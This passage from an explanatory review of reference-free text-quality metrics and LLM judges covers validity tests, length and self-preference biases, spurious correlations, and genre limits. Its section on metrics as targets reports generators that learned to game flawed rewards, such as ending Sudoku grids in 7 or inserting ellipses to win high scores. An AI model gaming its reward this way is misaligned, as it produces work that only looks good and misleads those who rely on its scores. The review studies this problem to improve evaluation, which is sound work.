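Here zᵢ is the text's standardised score for dimension i, the number of standard deviations above or below the average text, and μ is the mean of the text's zᵢ values. Suppose a text has 0.5 for grammaticality, 0.8 for focus and −1.0 for coherence. Its mean is 0.1, so Δ for coherence is 1.1. A dimension counts as a relative weakness if its Δ is at least one standard deviation of the Δ values for that dimension. A judge that gave all of a text's dimensions the same standardised score would always produce a Δ of 0 and could never identify a weakness.

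On this stricter test, GPT-4.1 had an F0.5 score of 33.7 out of 100 for finding relative weaknesses in the essays, compared with 31.4 for a single human rater and about 12 for random guessing. F0.5 combines the share of flagged weaknesses that are real with the share of real weaknesses found, and gives more weight to the first. For relative strengths, GPT-4.1 scored 32.0 and the human rater 34.6. GPT-4.1 could therefore distinguish the dimensions about as well as one person, but neither was reliable. The average of two human raters scored higher than all three LLMs tested.

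### What a convincing test would require

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must meet two conditions. Its verdict must change after a small edit that affects the quality in question, and must stay the same after an edit that doesn't. They prove that a judge can meet either condition without the other. For example, a judge that reacts to every edit meets only the first, and one that always gives a score of 3 meets only the second, so a test has to report both results.

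For writing quality, this means making several edits to the same text and deciding in advance which scores should fall. The edits could start from a sound version of the bridge summary:

| Edit | Grammaticality | Non-redundancy | Focus | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change "drivers have" to "drivers has" | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Restate the cracks in new words | Same | Falls | Same | Same |
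| Add the bakery sentence | Same | Same | Falls | May fall |
| Swap two sentences | Same | Same | Same | Falls |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The wording is "may fall" because the definitions overlap. A stray sentence can also interrupt the development of a text, so raters and judges would need the same instructions on whether to count it.

The edits should also be about equally serious. Otherwise, a judge could seem insensitive to sentence order just because the swapped sentences were easy to follow. Readers could rate how much each edit spoils the text. Each dimension should have a different group of readers, so that one person's overall impression doesn't affect the ratings on several dimensions.

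Artificially damaged texts may not have the same faults as the output of current systems, so the test also needs unedited output. Comparing texts by the same system would keep differences between good and bad systems from inflating the correlations. A coherence metric would then have to predict coherence ratings better than an overall quality score does. GPT-4.1's complexity score failed this kind of comparison on the essays.

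## What a score without a reference cannot show

Even a metric that measured every dimension of writing perfectly would not show whether a text is true. Suppose one version of the bridge summary gives the month of the closure as March and another as May. A metric that takes only the summary as input will score the two almost equally, and any small difference will not depend on which month is right.

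### Good writing with thin or false content

The DUC 2006 summary on global warming, which Dang reprints, got 5 overall but only 3 for content. The request was for theories about the causes and effects of global warming and for the arguments against them. The summary explains the main theory clearly and lists effects such as floods and droughts, but it gives the sceptics' position in a single sentence, with none of their arguments. A reader would have to know the request to notice that gap.

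An obvious reply is that a writing score was never meant to measure content. This is a good reply as long as people read the score that way. They misread it when they rank systems by it as if it covered overall quality, or when they take a correlation between writing and content as permission to measure only one of them. The data that Conroy and Dang published show how misleading such a correlation can be. The table gives Pearson correlations between average content ratings and average ratings for each writing quality:

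| Quality | Systems, 2006 | Systems, 2007 | Systems and human writers, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Non-redundancy | −0.38 | −0.43 | 0.72 |
| Referential clarity | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Focus | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The values in the last column are high mostly because people both wrote better and chose better content than the systems. Among the systems alone, the less repetitive ones tended to have worse content. Conroy and Dang attribute this to several weak systems, including the baseline, that had hardly any redundancy.

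Measuring content alone is also risky. The best systems had ROUGE scores close to those of the human writers, but the assessors rated every system's content significantly lower than the humans'. Part of that gap may come from the writing. The assessors were supposed to let bad writing affect the content rating only where it obscured information, but Conroy and Dang suspect that in 2007 they let it affect the rating in other cases too, because that year they had no separate overall score to give. A developer should therefore report both kinds of score, and shouldn't assume that style has no effect on human content ratings.

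### A metric as a model of good text

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general argument against these metrics. It has four steps:

1. A text generator is a function θ(x, y) that scores each possible output y for an input x, combined with a search for the output that scores highest.
2. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also scores outputs for a given input, so it could be used as a generator.
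3. Some output, ŷ = argmax M(x, y), gets the best possible score. A developer can search for it whenever the system runs, because the search needs no reference.
4. Other systems score higher the more their outputs resemble ŷ. A text that is better than ŷ loses points for being different.

The first three steps are true more or less by definition, but they don't show a problem on their own, because an ideal human judge would also have a favourite text for each input, and that text would be excellent. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, which needs evidence.

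Deutsch and colleagues tested two translation metrics and one summarisation metric. Prism-src is the average log-probability of a translation under a translation model, COMET-QE is trained on human ratings, and QuestEval checks whether the summary and the article answer the same questions. For each metric, a simple search found outputs that scored higher than every system in the test data. On one language pair, the best COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 to 0.478. But many of these outputs were average or worse according to reference-based metrics. One German sentence meant that a man wasn't ill but only had a bad hangover. Prism-src scored "he has only one powerful cat" higher than the human translation, because the German word for "hangover" also means "cat".

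The researchers then used the search results as references and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to them. Across systems, this similarity correlated on average at 0.95 with Prism-src, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval. This is good evidence for the resemblance part of step 4. The evidence that the search results were poor is weaker, since no human raters judged them.

Deutsch and colleagues accept that fluency can be judged without a reference, but argue that fluency metrics have the same bias. If perplexity defined fluency, the most fluent summariser would be the language model that computes the perplexity. They recommend reporting such scores as diagnostic statistics rather than trying to maximise them.

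This problem is more serious for some metrics than for others. Perplexity is probably the worst case, because the most probable text is often dull and repetitive (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021, *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*). A metric that learns from human ratings, like SUM-QE, may be less biased. COMET-QE was less likely than the other two metrics to rank human text below machine text, which Deutsch and colleagues attribute to its training on ratings that included human translations. A repetition rate doesn't favour any style, but it gives a perfect score to any nonsense without repeated phrases. If a metric ignores the input, the same text can get the best possible score for every request.

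One reply comes from a 2021 study by Agrawal and others, which found that Prism-src did not systematically overrate systems whose translations resembled its own. Deutsch and colleagues answer that the bias exists even if that study found no harm to the rankings. Ito and colleagues add that, in the same study, a translation model could correctly rank systems that translated better than it did, and that Kasai and others (2022) found that reference-free metrics beat reference-based ones when there were few references. Developers can also optimise for reference-based metrics, though only indirectly, because the reference isn't available when the system runs.

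On balance, the argument is a good reason not to declare one system better because of a slightly higher score, especially if its developers tuned it on the metric, but it is a much weaker objection to using the metric to find bad texts in a large collection.

### Simple features that imitate quality

A metric can also agree with human ratings because it tracks something much simpler than quality. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a test set that contains only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do very well on it, even as a measure of the quality of conversational replies.

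They found signs of this problem in real metrics. USL-H, a metric for dialogue, had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with human ratings on one dataset and 0.51 with the length of the reply. On another dataset, the correlations were 0.32 with human ratings and 0.36 with length. There, a simple combination of length and perplexity agreed with human ratings better than any of the trained metrics, although neither feature takes the conversation into account.

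The pattern was stronger for DAE, a metric of whether a summary is faithful to its article. Its scores correlated at 0.38 with human ratings but at 0.76 with density, a measure of the length of passages copied from the article. Copied text is usually faithful, so DAE ranked 80% of system pairs correctly. Among systems that were faithful but copied little, it ranked only 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

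Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric to predict faithfulness from an internal representation that made density hard to predict. This raised the accuracy to 59% on the difficult group and 85% overall. The experiment suggests that reliance on copying was part of the problem, although 59% is still not very good.

Faithfulness concerns content, but the same check is useful for metrics of writing quality. Before trusting a coherence metric, a developer can measure how well length alone predicts the human ratings, then test the metric on texts of similar length.

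### Length, style and authorship in LLM judges

LLM judges have a similar weakness. Ito and colleagues list higher ratings for longer texts among the known biases, and *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites 2025 evidence that judges give higher scores to wordy or stylised answers. This matters especially for redundancy, because a bonus for length could cancel the penalty for the repetition that made the text long.

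Model judges may also favour machine writing in general. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a judge based on the Qwen model gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, against 2490 for reviews by GPT-5.2. On the usual Elo scale, this gap would mean that a human review wins about one in 280,000 pairwise comparisons with a GPT-5.2 review. The judge and the winning model came from different companies, so choosing a judge from another company does not necessarily remove the problem.

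A judge model may prefer its own output because the style is familiar or because of what it has been told about the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by removing style. Ten models chose sets of story constraints from a shared pool and then judged one another's choices. Without labels, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. Labelling a choice "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

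Labels don't always lead to self-preference. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) varied the author named in a document's filename. For human-written texts, an Anthropic judge scored documents with a rival's label 0.279 higher, while a Google judge scored them 0.175 lower. The patterns were similar for LLM-written texts. A developer can avoid this bias by removing names and filenames before judging, but the effect of a familiar style is harder to remove when the writing itself is being judged.

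### When the metric becomes the target

Developers often use reference-free metrics to train systems. In reinforcement learning, the system writes a text, the metric gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely. This repeats thousands of times, so the system can learn to produce text that the metric wrongly scores highly.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, showed that a generator can earn high scores for mostly bad output. They used Sudoku grids, whose validity a program can check. They trained a reward model on a million grids, in which the only mislabelled grids were 500 invalid ones marked as valid, all ending in 7. The reward model was right on 99.3% of its test data. A generator trained on its scores soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7 and got an average reward above 0.8, but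 fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the examples produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

The reward model's accuracy was high because grids with this flaw were rare in the test data, but training made them common. A similar problem arose with a translation metric that Pang and colleagues trained on experts' error marks. The metric gave an ellipsis ("...") a nearly perfect score, and more than three quarters of the system's translations came to contain one.

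GRUEN's rules for focus and redundancy leave room for the same kind of exploitation. Here is an invented summary:

> Engineers closed the bridge in March. After that, nobody could drive across. Traffic over the water had come to a stop. The bridge carried drivers all spring.

The third sentence restates the second, and the fourth contradicts the first. But "the" and "bridge" are the only words that occur in more than one sentence, so no pair comes near the redundancy thresholds. All the sentences are about traffic and a bridge, so the focus rule probably wouldn't penalise them either. Writing a single sentence is even easier and can't lose points under either rule. "The article describes recent events in the town" would fit almost any local news story.

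Experiments with similar scores have had mixed results. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) trained a summariser without any example summaries. Its reward combined a coverage score, for including the article's key words, with a fluency score based on a language model's probabilities, and gave coverage five times the weight of fluency. At one point the system learned to write only summaries of the form "X talks with Y about the Z". The researchers added penalties for repeated three-word phrases, for unfinished summaries, and for using the same word in the same position in more than half of recent summaries.

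These penalties worked, and few of the final summaries had the faults they targeted. The fluency score was still a poor guide to grammar. One of the researchers checked 200 summaries from each of three systems without knowing which system had written them:

| System | Fluency score | Summaries with an ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Summary Loop | 0.627 | 18% |
| Bottom-Up | 0.538 | 15% |
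| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 0.508 | 7% |

The system with the highest fluency score produced the largest number of ungrammatical summaries, and the system with the lowest score produced the fewest. The lowest-scoring system mostly copied long passages from the articles, which probably kept its summaries grammatical. Human-written summaries had a fluency score of 0.612, slightly below the Summary Loop's.

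A coherence score can also rise without the text becoming more coherent. *An Entity-Driven Framework for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reports early experiments in which duplicating words raised the score from a coherence model intended as a reward. Adding repeated sentences to the model's training data as bad examples fixed this.

Optimising for a metric can also improve summaries. In *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), three volunteers compared summaries of 50 documents and preferred the system trained with a coherence reward, especially for its coherence. That system could only select sentences from the article, so it had few ways to produce nonsense. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) used question-answering metrics of content as the reward and also reported better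 human ratings than with ROUGE as the reward.

Lagutin and colleagues optimised a redundancy score by using one minus the share of repeated 4-grams as a reward. They combined this reward with an existing method for discouraging repetition. When the small version of GPT-2 chose the most probable word at each step, adding the reward reduced the share of repeated 4-grams from 5.6% to 0.5% compared with the existing method alone, while perplexity hardly changed. They reported no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the model also stopped repeating facts in new words.

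It is safer to leave such a score out of the reward and monitor it during training. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) monitors the repetition rate, using the higher of the rates for two-word and three-word sequences as a sign that a model is exploiting its reward. People should still read some of the outputs, because a model can learn a fault that neither the reward nor the monitored score covers.

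### Genres and languages

Most of these metrics assume ordinary English prose in full sentences. A refrain is deliberate repetition, which the redundancy rule penalizes, and a one-sentence refrain that occurs four times would reduce a poem's GRUEN score to zero.

Instructions also repeat themselves for good reason. GRUEN would deduct 0.2 for the recipe steps "Add the flour and stir for one minute" and "Add the sugar and stir for one minute", although the cook needs both. Bulleted lists cause a different problem. Zhu and Bhat split a text into sentences with a program that relies mainly on punctuation. If a list has no full stops, the program may treat it as one sentence, and GRUEN then deducts nothing however often the items repeat one another.

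In a conversation, "Yes, on Sunday" is a natural reply, although it would be a fragment in a summary. Whether "It reopened then" is clear depends on what the other speaker has just said, which a metric computed from the reply alone can't take into account.

A fluency score can vary widely within one genre. Laban and colleagues' score was 0.75 for the headline "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" but 0.16 for "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap". People wrote both, and a football fan would easily understand the second.

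Fiction has qualities that none of the DUC questions cover. Wang and Zhou's *SAGE* (2026), which is unrelated to the chatbot-testing system of the same name, uses an LLM judge to rate stories for cultural, emotional and philosophical depth. On a five-point scale, well-known literary stories averaged 4.02, magazine fiction 3.85 and stories by older language models 2.83. But the judge gave nearly the same average scores when it saw only the title and author. Wang and Zhou consider this a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the scores don't depend much on the writing.

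The first obstacle to scoring text in other languages is training data. GRUEN's grammaticality module is trained on CoLA, which contains only English sentences, so it can't simply be applied to Italian or Russian. Ito and colleagues list counterparts of CoLA for both languages that a developer could use to train a replacement.

The redundancy rules would need changes as well. Chinese and Japanese don't normally put spaces between words, so a program must split the text into words before it can count the ones that two sentences share. In Finnish, a repeated noun often has a different ending, so a rule that matches whole words misses the repetition. Even the DUC definition doesn't transfer exactly. It treats a repeated name as a fault where "he" would do, but in Italian it is often more natural to leave out the pronoun.
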